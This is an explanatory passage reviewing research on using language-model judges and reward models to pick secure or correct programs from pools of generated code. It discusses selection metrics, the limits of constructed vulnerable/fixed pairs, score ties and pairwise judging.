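Rahman and colleagues ran the unit tests first and then compared selectors only in decisive pools from the eleven open models. Their main auditor was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They also tried a simpler method, in which they asked the same model whether the program contains a vulnerability and measured the probability of "yes". Another selector, generator uncertainty, keeps the program whose tokens had the highest average probability under the generator.

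The first column of results is for six candidates, the second is for the 1,305 decisive pools in the main comparison, and the third is for the subset of those pools whose tasks were not used to design the method. The last column covers a sample small enough to run through a paid frontier model.

| Secure picks (%) | Six candidates | 1,305 pools | 392 held-out pools | Judge sample, 120 pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
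| Audit pressure, 32B auditor | 74.3 | 74 | 71 | 76.7 |
| Yes/no probability, same 32B model | 74.2 | 73 | 72 | 75 |
| Audit pressure, generator audits itself | 67.5 | 64 | 61 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol naming vulnerable lines | – | – | – | 68.0 |
| Generator uncertainty | 64.7 | 60 | 62 | 52.5 |
| Static analysers | 55.7 | 55 | 54 | 55 |
| Random | 54.0 | 53 | 52 | 52.9 |

Over the 1,305 pools, audit pressure beat random picking by 21.6 points (95% interval 18.8 to 24.1) and recovered 46% of the headroom. So a judge can find real differences among programs that all passed their tests, even though Ramesh and Huang's softer scores seemed too tightly clustered to matter.

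The plain question did just as well, which suggests that most of the benefit came from having a capable model read the code, and little from comparing two reviews. It also shows that a one-word answer can give a fine-grained score. Two programs that both get a "yes" may have probabilities of 0.71 and 0.93 for that answer, so the selector can rank them even though the printed answers are the same. Audit pressure has the advantage of also helping to locate the flaw. It ranked the vulnerable statement first in 58% of insecure programs, compared with 9% for a random order.

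Some generators could not tell secure programs from insecure ones when auditing their own code. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B chose a secure program in 50% of its decisive pools, below the 56% expected at random. The 32B auditor chose one in 84% of the same pools, so the programs did differ in ways that a model could detect. Static analysers also failed to separate the programs, flagging a relevant weakness in only 15% of insecure programs and 12% of secure ones.

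The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol needs more care because its interval overlaps with the one for audit pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure is 68.0% (interval 62.7 to 73.6), and the figure for audit pressure is 76.7% (69.2 to 83.3). Since both selectors chose from the same pools, comparing them pool by pool would be a more precise test than comparing two separate intervals.

GPT-5.6 Sol also had a different task from audit pressure. It was instructed to name vulnerable lines, not to rank programs, so it produced no graded score. It put the vulnerable line first in 70% of the insecure programs in its sample, against 54% for audit pressure. Ties may explain why it was better at finding the flaw but worse at choosing the safer program. The experiment can't confirm this, and it doesn't show how GPT-5.6 Sol would do if asked for the probability of "yes" or shown two programs side by side.

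Another reason for caution about the exact figures is that SecCodePLT supplied 91% of the programs, so the results are mostly about short Python tasks from a public benchmark that the models may have seen. The auditor was also one of the eleven generators, but leaving out its programs made no difference.

### From ranking pairs to choosing from a pool

The within-task AUROC, written A, measures how well a selector ranks programs for one task. It is the chance that, given one secure and one insecure program, the selector rates the secure one as safer. A coin flip gives 0.5, and audit pressure with the 32B auditor gives 0.72. For a pool with g secure and b insecure programs, Rahman and colleagues prove that

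A^b ≤ P(secure pick) ≤ 1 − (1 − A)^g

The lower limit comes from considering a pool with one secure program, which the selector picks only if it beats all b insecure ones. If those comparisons were independent, the chance would be A^b. But they all involve the same secure program, and a program that scores well enough to beat one rival will probably beat the others, so the true chance is at least A^b. Adding more secure programs can only raise it. The upper limit follows from the same argument applied to a single insecure program that has to beat g secure ones.

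| Pool | Random pick | Lower limit, A = 0.72 | Upper limit, A = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 secure, 1 insecure | 50% | 72% | 72% |
| 5 secure, 1 insecure | 83% | 72% | 99.8% |
| 3 secure, 3 insecure | 50% | 37% | 98% |
| 1 secure, 5 insecure | 17% | 19% | 72% |

The limits are exact for a pair and wide for most larger pools. In two of these rows, the guaranteed rate is lower than the rate for random picking, so the bound alone doesn't show that a selector is useful. In pools with a single insecure program, audit pressure picked a secure one 86% of the time, well above the guaranteed 72%. A random pick from such a pool is secure 50% of the time with two candidates and 83% with six, so how good 86% is depends on pool size.

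The proof assumes that the scores in each group are independent draws and that there are no ties. A judge that rates programs with whole numbers from 0 to 10 produces ties. The value of A also varies from task to task, and 0.72 is a summary over many tasks.

An AUROC measured across tasks can't replace A. Over the whole collection, the CWE type alone predicts whether a working program is insecure with an AUROC of 0.77, which is higher than 0.72. But it gives every program in a pool the same score, so it selects no better than chance. The same issue arises with the within-prompt correlation between scores and quality for judges that give graded ratings.

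### The gain over all pools

The 74% rate applies only to decisive pools, which leave out the tasks a model always gets right and the ones it always gets wrong. A random pick from these pools succeeds about half the time, however safe the model is. The rate is therefore not the share of secure programs a developer would receive. Even with no selector, 76% of the safest open model's working programs were secure.

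When Rahman and colleagues removed the unit tests and looked only at picks that worked, the programs picked by audit pressure were secure 87% of the time, compared with 74% for random picks. Audit pressure's rate is higher than in the earlier condition, but its gain over random picking is smaller.

The number of decisive pools allows a rough estimate of the benefit to a developer. *SPLASH* defines a pool as a set of candidates from one model for one task, so eleven open models and 899 tasks give at most 9,889 pools. The 1,305 decisive pools are 13.2% of that maximum. No gain is possible in the other pools, so a gain of 21.6 points in the decisive pools comes to 2.9 points overall. A perfect selector would gain about 6.2 points overall. These overall figures are calculated from the published counts, and Rahman and colleagues do not report them.

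The estimate depends on what we count:

- Some of the 9,889 pairs have no working program. About 60% of all programs worked, so at least about 60% of pairs must have one. Leaving out the others could raise the gain to 4.7 points at most.
- The count of siblings kept the two temperatures apart, and the 1,305 pools may do the same, since their gain of 21.6 points doesn't quite match the 20.3 points for six candidates. If they cover both temperatures separately, there could be up to 19,778 pools and the gain would be only 1.4 points.

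Measured over all 9,889 pairs, the gain ranges from 1.3 points for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite to 4.2 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Qwen3.6-27B had only 68 decisive pools across its 899 tasks, so a 19-point gain in those pools was a 1.4-point gain overall. Temperature could also affect the overall gain by changing the number of decisive pools. The gains within decisive pools were almost identical, 21.3 and 21.6 points, at the two temperature settings, but a setting that produced twice as many decisive pools would still double the overall gain.

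On the 80 tasks from CWEval and the paper's own set, 101 pools were decisive out of at most 880 pairs. The gain was 27.5 points in the decisive pools and 3.2 points overall. If a random pick succeeds in about half of the decisive pools, a perfect selector would gain 5 to 6 points overall, at the low end of the 5 to 9 points estimated earlier from Peng and colleagues' results.

Selection can improve security even less for the frontier models. Only 6% of Claude Opus 5's working programs were insecure, so replacing all of them with secure ones would add 6 points. Selection can't achieve most of that gain, because when Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an insecure program, the model's other programs for the same task usually had a flaw too.

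## Models trained or tested to rank code by security

Most of the selectors in *SPLASH* used general-purpose models with no special security training. A reward model trained on known vulnerabilities might choose better in decisive pools, although it couldn't make those pools more common. Two research groups built such models in 2026, and a third tested how well ordinary models choose between vulnerable code and its repaired version. Much of their evidence comes from pairs that researchers assembled to contain one secure and one insecure program. A model that does well on such pairs may still do badly at choosing among several programs that one generator wrote for the same task.

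### Scoring a program block by block

In *SecCodePRM*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) trained a process reward model, which scores each step of an answer as well as the whole answer. Each step is a block of code between blank lines. After each block, the model estimates whether that block is secure given the code before it, so it can flag a flaw before the program is complete enough to test.

Training requires a label for every block. The labels come mainly from pairs made up of a vulnerable function and the version that fixed it:

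1. A script splits both versions into blocks, drops those that contain only comments, and merges fragments such as a lone `return 0;` with a neighbouring block that has the same label.
2. An alignment algorithm finds the differences between the two versions.
3. Any block of the vulnerable version that overlaps a difference gets the label "vulnerable". Its other blocks get "secure", as does every block of the fixed version.
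4. If other functions call the flawed code, their blocks also get "vulnerable".
5. Where no fixed version exists, every block gets the label of its whole function, which comes from a static analyser or a human expert.

These labels are noisy. Step 3 marks every changed block as vulnerable, even if the developer only renamed a variable there, and step 5 marks harmless blocks as vulnerable in any vulnerable function. The resulting model is also far from exact about location, but it did much better than the general models that Yu and colleagues prompted for the same task. On test functions from the SVEN dataset, 45% of the blocks it flagged were labeled "vulnerable", and it found 56% of the blocks with that label.

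The training data excluded two well-known datasets because their vulnerable examples could be three times as long as the secure ones. A model could have scored well on them by measuring length.

A block's score r is the estimated probability that it is secure minus the probability that it is vulnerable, so it lies between −1 and 1. The program's score is a weighted average:

R = Σ w(i) × r(i), where w(i) = exp(−r(i)/τ) / Σ exp(−r(j)/τ)

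The minus sign gives risky blocks more weight, and a smaller τ increases the emphasis. Suppose nine blocks of a program score 0.9 and a tenth, which contains an SQL injection, scores −0.8. A second program scores 0.6 on all ten blocks. A plain average favours the first program by 0.73 to 0.60. The first program's weighted score is 0.26 with τ = 1 and −0.80 with τ = 0.2, while the second program's is 0.60 in both cases. Good code elsewhere does not make up for one vulnerability, which is also why audit pressure uses the worst statement.

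Yu and colleagues compared several ways of combining the block scores on SVEN's code-writing tasks, with ten samples per task. They measured the security of the chosen programs with CodeQL and ran no functional tests. A random pick was secure about 75% of the time and a perfect pick 92%. The best combinations reached 85%, closing 10 of the 17 points between random and perfect. A weighted average with the sign reversed, so that the safest blocks counted most, reached only 62%, worse than a random pick.

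Converting that same average to a binary score (1 if it is at least zero, 0 otherwise) brought the result back up to 85%, even though a binary score must leave ties among ten programs. A coarse score can therefore beat a fine one if the extra detail is misleading. The evidence is thin, though, because the gaps may amount to a few picks. The percentages 62, 85 and 92 would fit 8, 11 and 12 tasks out of 13.

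### Ranking 20 programs on CWEval

Yu and colleagues also sampled 20 programs for each CWEval task and compared SecCodePRM's ranking of them with rankings by likelihood under the generator and by QwenPRM, a process reward model with no security training. In the table, func@k is the share of tasks for which at least one of the k top-ranked programs works, and safe@k is the share for which at least one both works and is secure.

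| Generator | Ranking | func@1 | func@3 | func@5 | safe@1 | safe@3 | safe@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Likelihood | 56.81 | 65.83 | 68.77 | 32.65 | 40.21 | 42.97 |
| | QwenPRM | 57.14 | 64.71 | 70.59 | 38.66 | 46.22 | 51.26 |
| | SecCodePRM | 59.66 | 67.22 | 68.91 | 42.86 | 47.06 | 49.58 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Likelihood | 67.06 | 72.31 | 74.03 | 41.64 | 45.46 | 46.90 |
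| | QwenPRM | 73.11 | 79.83 | 81.51 | 47.90 | 56.30 | 56.30 |
| | SecCodePRM | 78.15 | 80.67 | 82.35 | 54.62 | 57.98 | 57.98 |

If a developer takes only the top program, SecCodePRM beats the likelihood ranking by 10.2 points for the smaller generator and 13.0 for the larger one. QwenPRM, which has no security training, beats the likelihood ranking by 6.0 and 6.3 points. At k = 5, QwenPRM beats SecCodePRM for the smaller generator, although Yu and colleagues write that SecCodePRM comes first throughout.

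Some of the gain comes from picking working programs more often. For Qwen3-Coder, SecCodePRM's top pick works 78% of the time, up from 67%. If the extra working programs were secure as often as the others, they would account for 6.9 of the 13.0 points. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the same calculation gives 1.6 of the 10.2 points, so most of that gain comes from better security.

Yu and colleagues don't report how a random or a perfect pick would score on CWEval, but their likelihood figures at k = 1 look like the expected score of a random pick. A method that picks one program for each of CWEval's 119 tasks must succeed on a whole number of tasks, and the scores of both reward models fit this (42.86% is 51 tasks). The likelihood figure of 32.65% would be 38.85 tasks, but it matches 777 of the 2,380 programs in all the pools. That is the average over every sample, which is the expected score of a random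 pick. The likelihood figure for the other generator fits the same pattern.

The perfect pick must reach at least 51.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder, because QwenPRM's top five contained a secure, working program that often. If the likelihood figures at k = 3 and k = 5 are also random draws, they set an upper limit. In the hardest case, where only one of a task's 20 programs is good, three draws find it 15% of the time and five draws find it 25% of the time. The remaining 75% chance of missing it is 7.5 times the 10-point rise from three draws to five. This ratio is lower for tasks with more good programs, so the perfect pick can exceed safe@5 by at most 7.5 times the rise from safe@3 to safe@5, which puts it at 63.7% or less. Within these limits, SecCodePRM recovers between 33% and 55% of the headroom.

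For Qwen3-Coder, the same reasoning implies that at most 68 tasks had a good program anywhere in the pool, yet SecCodePRM's top three contained one on 69. If the likelihood figures are random draws, the two rankings can't have used the same 20 programs, and the 13-point gain may partly reflect different samples. Sampling conditions can make this much difference. Al Mamun and Uddin's single programs from Qwen3-Coder-30B were secure and working 54.6% of the time on CWEval, the same rate that SecCodePRM reached by choosing from 20.

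### Security pairs from commits and synthetic repairs

Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, trained reward models of six sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, to score code on five criteria: function, speed, memory use, readability and security. An instruction tells the model which criterion to apply. Each training example is a preference pair, and the main part of the training loss is

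−log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A score gap of 2 corresponds to 88% confidence that the first program is better. The loss falls as the better program's lead grows.

The largest source of pairs is 126,586 commits, which are recorded changes to a project. To find security-related commits, the researchers searched for terms such as "sql injection", "use-after-free" and "hardcoded password", then trained a classifier to find more. They kept only changes to a single file that developers had merged into the project and not reversed. Several language models checked that each change served one purpose, and a model then wrote a request that either version of the code could plausibly answer. The researchers treated the new version as the better program in each pair.

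Two synthetic datasets added more security pairs, 37,690 from ProSec and 1,354 from CyberNative. Both match vulnerable code with generated repairs. Paul and colleagues also had a model insert bugs into about 55,000 correct programs, but their prompt excluded security flaws, so those pairs cover only functional correctness.

The benchmark has about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages, and 991 of the pairs are for judging security. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better program gets the higher score.

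| Accuracy (%) | Function | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis 0.6B | 77.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Themis 8B | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| Themis 14B | 92.7 | 86.1 | 94.5 | 87.3 | 95.4 |
| Themis 32B | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 |
| Athene-RM-70B (general) | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| AceCodeRM-32B (code correctness) | 73.7 | 57.9 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 49.6 |
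| LMUnit-72B (writes its scores as text) | 39.1 | 20.2 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 14.5 |

Security is among the easier criteria for Themis, and even its smallest version beats Athene-RM-70B, the best of the other models on this criterion. AceCodeRM does no better than chance at ranking code by security, so training on correctness alone doesn't guarantee that ability.

LMUnit's 14.5% is far below chance, but the model is unlikely to prefer vulnerable code six times out of seven. Paul and colleagues attribute the result to the low resolution of scores written as text, which suggests that many pairs tied and that ties counted as errors. If so, LMUnit often failed to choose because its scores were too coarse, not because the programs were too similar.

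Some of Themis's accuracy on security may come from cues that have little to do with security. The researchers trained versions of the 8B model on one criterion each. The version trained only on functional pairs still chose the more secure program 75.6% of the time, and those trained only on speed, memory or readability did so 68% to 69% of the time. The underlying language model may already have contained some information about vulnerabilities. But each version also learned to prefer improved code, and a security fix may resemble other improvements. Training on security pairs alone gave 87.3%, compared with 93.3% for training on all five criteria.

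The benchmark also resembles the training data. Of its 991 security pairs, 769 come from commits, which were collected in much the same way as the training data but from later dates and different projects. A model wrote both programs in only 27 of the security pairs.

### Choosing between a vulnerable function and its fix

*TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026) tests 14 language models on a similar choice without training them for it. Each pair shows a function before and after a vulnerability was fixed, and comes from an entry in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) database. CVE lists individual vulnerabilities found in real software, whereas CWE lists types of weakness. In one pair, from the MiniUPnP project, the function copies a network address within memory, and the fix adds a check that the source address exists. Without that check, an attacker could crash the program.

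The prompt shows the two versions in random order, labeled A and B, and the model must answer with one letter. In the first form of the prompt, the model must choose the version it prefers, with no mention of security. In the second, it must choose "the most secure implementation". The score is the share of pairs in which the model chooses the fixed version, so guessing gives 0.5. Each model judged 500 pairs in C or C++ and 500 in Java.

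| Model | C/C++, no hint | Change with security hint | Java, no hint | Change with security hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0.878 | +0.002 | 0.836 | +0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.866 | +0.002 | 0.846 | +0.006 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.864 | +0.020 | 0.834 | +0.010 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.858 | +0.032 | 0.814 | +0.022 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.752 | +0.046 | 0.738 | +0.092 |
| Codestral 2508 | 0.680 | −0.072 | 0.646 | −0.066 |
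| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.480 | +0.068 | 0.488 | +0.100 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.756 | +0.021 | 0.740 | +0.029 |

The scores range from 0.48 to 0.89. With 500 pairs, a score near 0.87 has a margin of error of about 0.03, so the order of the top four is unreliable. The security hint raised the average score by 0.021 for C and C++ and by 0.029 for Java. Thirteen models improved in both languages, but the score of Codestral, a code-specialised model, fell by about 0.07 in each.

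The hint adds no information about the two functions, so a change in score reflects how a model responds to the question as well as what it can detect. Asking explicitly about security in a judge prompt is usually worthwhile, but Codestral's result is a reason to test the prompt on the model being used.

Models may have scored high without a hint because they noticed the vulnerability, or simply because they prefer code with an extra check. Fixes tend to add code. In PrimeVul, another collection of such pairs, Yu and colleagues count an average of 1,491 tokens before the fix and 1,528 after it. A model may also have seen the fixed version more often in training, since that version stays in the public project. Damie and colleagues acknowledge that training data may overlap with their benchmark.

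### Why constructed pairs are easier than natural pools

Every constructed pair contains a secure program and an insecure one, but a natural pool, made up of one model's samples for one task, often doesn't contain both. In *SPLASH*, 86% of insecure working programs came from pools with no secure program, so even a good judge often can't choose a secure one.

If GLM-5's score of 0.878 carried over unchanged to pools with one secure and one insecure program, the model would beat a random pick by about 38 percentage points in those pools. If such pools made up only about 13% of the total, as the counts in *SPLASH* suggest, the average gain across all pools would be about 5 percentage points.

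When every candidate has the same flaw, the judge also has no safe version for comparison. In the MiniUPnP pair, the fixed version shows which check to look for. If every candidate lacks that check, the judge has to notice its absence unaided before it can reject the whole pool. Judging functions one at a time can be much harder than comparing them. Yu and colleagues reproduce PrimeVul figures in which GPT-4 labelled both the vulnerable function and its fix correctly in only 13% of pairs and called both vulnerable in 54%. Random guessing got both right in 23%.

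The programs in a decisive pool may still differ in much more than security. A fix typically changes only a few lines, whereas two samples from a generator may use different libraries, names and structures, and one may not work. A judge that favors tidy or thorough code will often choose the fix in a constructed pair, but in a natural pool the tidiest program may be the vulnerable one.

Reward models with almost the same accuracy on functional pairs can differ widely in how well they rank larger sets of solutions. Paul and colleagues had reward models rank 40 solutions to each of a set of programming-contest problems, then compared the rankings with test results. The solutions came from several models and had not been built to differ in one respect. Athene-RM-70B, CodeScaler-8B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B all scored between 87.3% and 87.7% on functional pairs. Their rank correlations with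 the test results, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, were about 0.44 for CodeScaler, about 0.38 for Skywork, and between −0.06 and 0.13 for Athene, depending on the programming language. CodeScaler specialises in contest problems, which probably helped it.

Themis 32B did best, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.54. This experiment didn't test security, so there is no result on natural pools to compare with Themis's 94.6% on security pairs. SecCodePRM has results on both security pairs and natural pools. It labelled both functions correctly in 93.7% of PrimeVul's pairs, but recovered at most about 55% of the headroom on Qwen2.5-Coder's samples, if the likelihood figures are random draws. The two tests differ in programming languages, and SecCodePRM had trained on other pairs from PrimeVul, so the drop has more than one possible cause.

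### Does writing secure code require recognising it?

Damie and colleagues defend their benchmark by arguing that a model that can't reliably identify the secure version of a function is unlikely to write secure code. They compare this with research on privacy, where an attacker who can't even tell whether a record was in the training data is unlikely to reconstruct it. They don't test the claim on code that the 14 models wrote.

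Results from *SPLASH* count against the idea that a model must be able to recognize secure code in order to write it. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B did no better than chance when it chose among its own programs. Yet at least 40% of its working programs were secure, since no open model in that experiment exceeded 60% insecure. A strict prerequisite would allow no such exception, but one small model and one method of asking are not enough to settle the matter.

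A plausible reason for the exception is that a model can write a parameterised query because nearly every similar example in its training data used one. It doesn't need to compare that query with an unsafe alternative or know why it is safer. Answering "A or B" also requires the model to read two long functions, find the difference and follow the instruction. Codestral's lower score with the security hint shows that a model can fail this test for reasons other than a lack of security knowledge.

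A weaker and more plausible claim is that models which recognise secure code better also tend to write it better. Anthropic's newer models scored higher on the C and C++ pairs (0.752 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.808 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.864 for Claude Opus 4.6), and newer models generally write safer code too. But general improvement could raise both abilities without either depending on the other.

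Researchers could use CWEval's reference solutions to test more directly whether a model must be able to recognize secure code in order to write it. They could ask the model to choose between the secure and insecure solutions to a task, then count how often its own programs for that task are secure. If recognition is a prerequisite, the model should rarely write secure code for tasks where it chooses the insecure solution.

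## Why a judge that agrees with the labels can still choose badly

Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its scores with reference labels across many tasks. But a selector has to rank the candidates for a single task, and a judge can pass the broad check while doing this badly. Landesberg measured the gap between overall agreement and ranking within a task, using answers to chat questions. The effects may differ in size for code, but the same arithmetic applies.

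### Good agreement, poor choices

Landesberg used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four answers. Llama-3.3-70B wrote two under the same instructions and a third under different ones, and the larger Llama-405B wrote the fourth. GPT-5 scored each answer separately, using whole numbers from 0 to 100. Landesberg used a reference score that came with the dataset as a proxy for true quality.

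Across all answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. The correlation fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores. Recovery was 21.0% (95% interval 18.9 to 23.3). GPT-5 chose the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random pick.

The two correlations differ because some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. Differences between prompts account for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's. Only 19% and 26% are left for differences among the answers to one prompt. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the agreement at each level:

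r = √(0.81 × 0.74) × r(between) + √(0.19 × 0.26) × r(within)

With r = 0.47 and r(within) = 0.27, r(between) is 0.53, so the between-prompt term contributes 0.41 and the within-prompt term 0.06. Nearly all of the 0.47 is agreement about which prompts have good answers, which can't affect the choice among answers to the same prompt. With the same r(between) and split of variance, a judge whose scores were uncorrelated with quality within prompts would still reach 0.41, and one whose scores were perfectly correlated with it would reach only 0.63. A judge of code could likewise agree with security labels by recognising the tasks that usually go wrong. In *SPLASH*, the CWE type alone produced such agreement.

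Candidates that are easy to reject inflate the figures further. The dataset has a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, and including it raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the other four answers.

### When candidates share the top score

Suppose a judge scores four candidates for each of two tasks, one easy and one hard.

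| Task | True quality | Judge's scores | Random pick | Judge's pick | Best pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | 90, 90, 90, 90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Hard | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The judge's scores have a correlation of 0.96 with true quality, yet its recovery is zero because every pick is random. If the judge instead marks down the worst candidate in each task and leaves the other three tied, the expected quality of its pick on the easy task rises to 0.83. It then recovers a third of the headroom without identifying the best candidate.

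GPT-5 behaved much like this improved judge. It used about 20 of the 101 possible scores and gave equal scores to 66.5% of pairs, compared with 16.1% for the reference scores. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two answers shared the top score on 99% of them. Almost all of its gain must therefore have come from ruling out weaker answers.

*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this depends on the form of the question. Three judges scored the same 15,406 chat answers, about four per prompt, in several formats. The table gives the range over the three judges. The effective number of levels is 1 divided by the chance that two random answers get the same score. The last column shows how often the chosen answer was one the reference rated best.

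| Format | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie at the top | Chose a top-rated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1.7 to 2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1 to 5 | 3.3 to 4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 7.0 to 9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |
| Random pick | – | – | 36% |

A scale with 101 values effectively had fewer than ten, largely because between 75% and nearly 100% of the judges' scores were multiples of five. It still beat the accept-or-reject format by 6 to 11 points for every judge, so asking for a finer score is an easy improvement.

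### Breaking ties does not guarantee better choices

Landesberg simulated a judge with a fixed amount of noise and rounded its scores. Recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. Rounding to 20 levels lowered recovery by less than three points, though Landesberg takes the result as confirmation that 20 levels are a meaningful bottleneck. The more likely problem is that GPT-5 gave most answers to the same prompt the same one or two scores, and offering it more levels might not change that.

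Averaging repeated scores can separate tied answers, because a judge's score for the same answer varies between runs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that when judges rated the same answer ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent one. When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer, ties at the top fell from 99% to 29% of prompts, but the accuracy of the judge's choices rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

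A less compute-intensive way to get fractional scores is to average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it, much as *SPLASH* used the probability of "yes". *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found these averages more accurate than the single most likely score and attributed the difference to ties.

Rescaling the scores afterwards can't help, because it leaves their order unchanged. When Landesberg tried it on five judges, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery did not improve.

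Ties are only part of the problem. Four of the same five judges tied on 55% to 61% of pairs, yet their recovery ranged from 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 47.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, because some were better at ordering answers. The fifth, GPT-5.2, had both fewer ties (24.8%) and higher recovery (69.4%).

### Comparing answers in pairs

A judge that sees two answers together can favour one without having to express the difference on a scale. Landesberg asked GPT-5 which answer was better in each of 7,000 pairs, allowing a tie only if the two were indistinguishable. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%.

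The most informative pairs are the 3,662 in which GPT-5 gave both answers the same score when it scored them separately, although the reference preferred one. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly, it nearly always chose one, and it was right 78.5% of the time. It could therefore detect many differences that its separate scores did not reflect.

The 61.2% figure is still optimistic, because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the pairs matched a normal answer with a deliberately unhelpful one. Landesberg also ran three tests with four candidates, and their results conflict.

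| Test | Judge | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| 3,741 prompts, some comparisons missing | GPT-5 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| 100 prompts, all six comparisons | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| 40 prompts, all six comparisons | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

In the two tests that included every comparison, pairwise judging did worse than separate scoring and used more than twice as many tokens. These tests are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far from its 21.0% on the main benchmark that the 40 prompts can't be typical. The larger test favours pairwise judging, but almost none of its prompts had all six comparisons. It is therefore unclear whether pairwise judging helps when choosing among four chat answers.

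Position bias can make a judge choose badly. Gondara and colleagues found that two of their judges favored the second answer shown, while the third, Nemotron, favored the first. When the two answers were identical, Nemotron declared a tie only 42% of the time. In a tournament that always showed the earlier-listed answer first, Nemotron chose the first of four answers for 67.5% of prompts, whereas an unbiased judge would have chosen it for about 25%. Showing each pair in both orders cancels a constant position bias but doubles the number of calls.

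Landesberg's four answers came from different models or instructions, whereas a developer usually samples one model repeatedly. He also tested repeated sampling, with four answers from Llama-3.3-70B to each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation 0.29, but recovery was only 2.2%, far below the 29% that the gain formula predicts. With only 24 prompts, the 2.2% could easily be far from the true value, but it suggests that a judge validated on answers from several models may do worse on samples from one model.

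His evidence closest to code comes from 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, where every answer is either right or wrong. Only 30% of the variance in correctness lay between problems, so the overall correlation (0.38) was less likely to mislead. The within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30%.

### Pairwise judging on programs

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of judging on code. Each model rated its own programs from 1 to 10, seeing either one program at a time or two together.

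On one problem, only four of 16 programs were correct, but the model gave 12 of the 16 a score of 10 out of 10 when it saw them separately. The one it selected was too slow for large inputs. When the model compared programs in pairs, it picked a faster one that passed. On another problem, it gave the only correct program 8 out of 10 and an incorrect one 10. Here the separate scores ranked the programs wrongly rather than tying them, and pairwise comparison corrected the mistake.

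Singh and colleagues used at most 48 calls to compare 16 programs, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Their method first compares each program with a few others, then pairs programs with similar records, as in a Swiss chess tournament. A win counts for more when the two ratings are further apart, so a 9 against a 3 counts for more than a 6 against a 5.

On the CodeContests benchmark, pairwise judging raised the share of correct picks from 66.1% to 73.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 39.4% to 46.1% for Qwen3-4B. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 real software issues from SWE-bench Lite. Choosing the first patch resolved 26.3% of the issues, choosing the patch with the best separate score resolved 28.3%, and choosing the pairwise winner resolved 33.3%. With 64 calls in total for writing and judging, Qwen3-4B averaged about 45% on the coding benchmarks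 with pairwise judging and 33% without it, so extra judging calls don't explain the advantage.

These results are more consistent than Landesberg's, perhaps because a program is either correct or not, while choosing between two decent chat answers is partly a matter of taste.

### Training a judge to choose between programs

In *DAJ*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small judge to read a programming problem and two candidate programs, reason about them in writing, and pick the one more likely to pass all the tests, including hidden ones.

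Running the tests shows whether the judge chose well, so training needs no human labels. The judge gets a reward of 1 for choosing a program that passes, 0.5 for choosing one that fails, and 0 for an answer in the wrong format. Reinforcement learning then makes the judge more likely to repeat the reasoning that led to good choices.

Judges often train on easier problems and weaker programs than they later meet. In this experiment, hard problems made up 23% of the training set and 47% of the test set. Two Qwen coding models wrote the training programs, while the main test used programs from the stronger DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale. Qin and colleagues therefore gave the training examples adjustable weights and set aside a smaller "meta set" of newer problems with programs from stronger models. Training alternates between two steps:

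1. The judge learns from the training examples, in proportion to their weights.
2. The method raises the weight of examples that move the judge in a direction that also reduces its loss on the meta set, and lowers the weight of those that move it the other way.

In simplified form, the change in the weight of example i is proportional to g(i) · g(meta), the dot product of the gradients of the example's loss and the meta set's loss. A gradient measures how a loss changes with each of the judge's parameters, so the product is positive when training on the example also lowers the loss on the meta set. The weights can apply to single examples or to groups, such as hard problems from one contest site.

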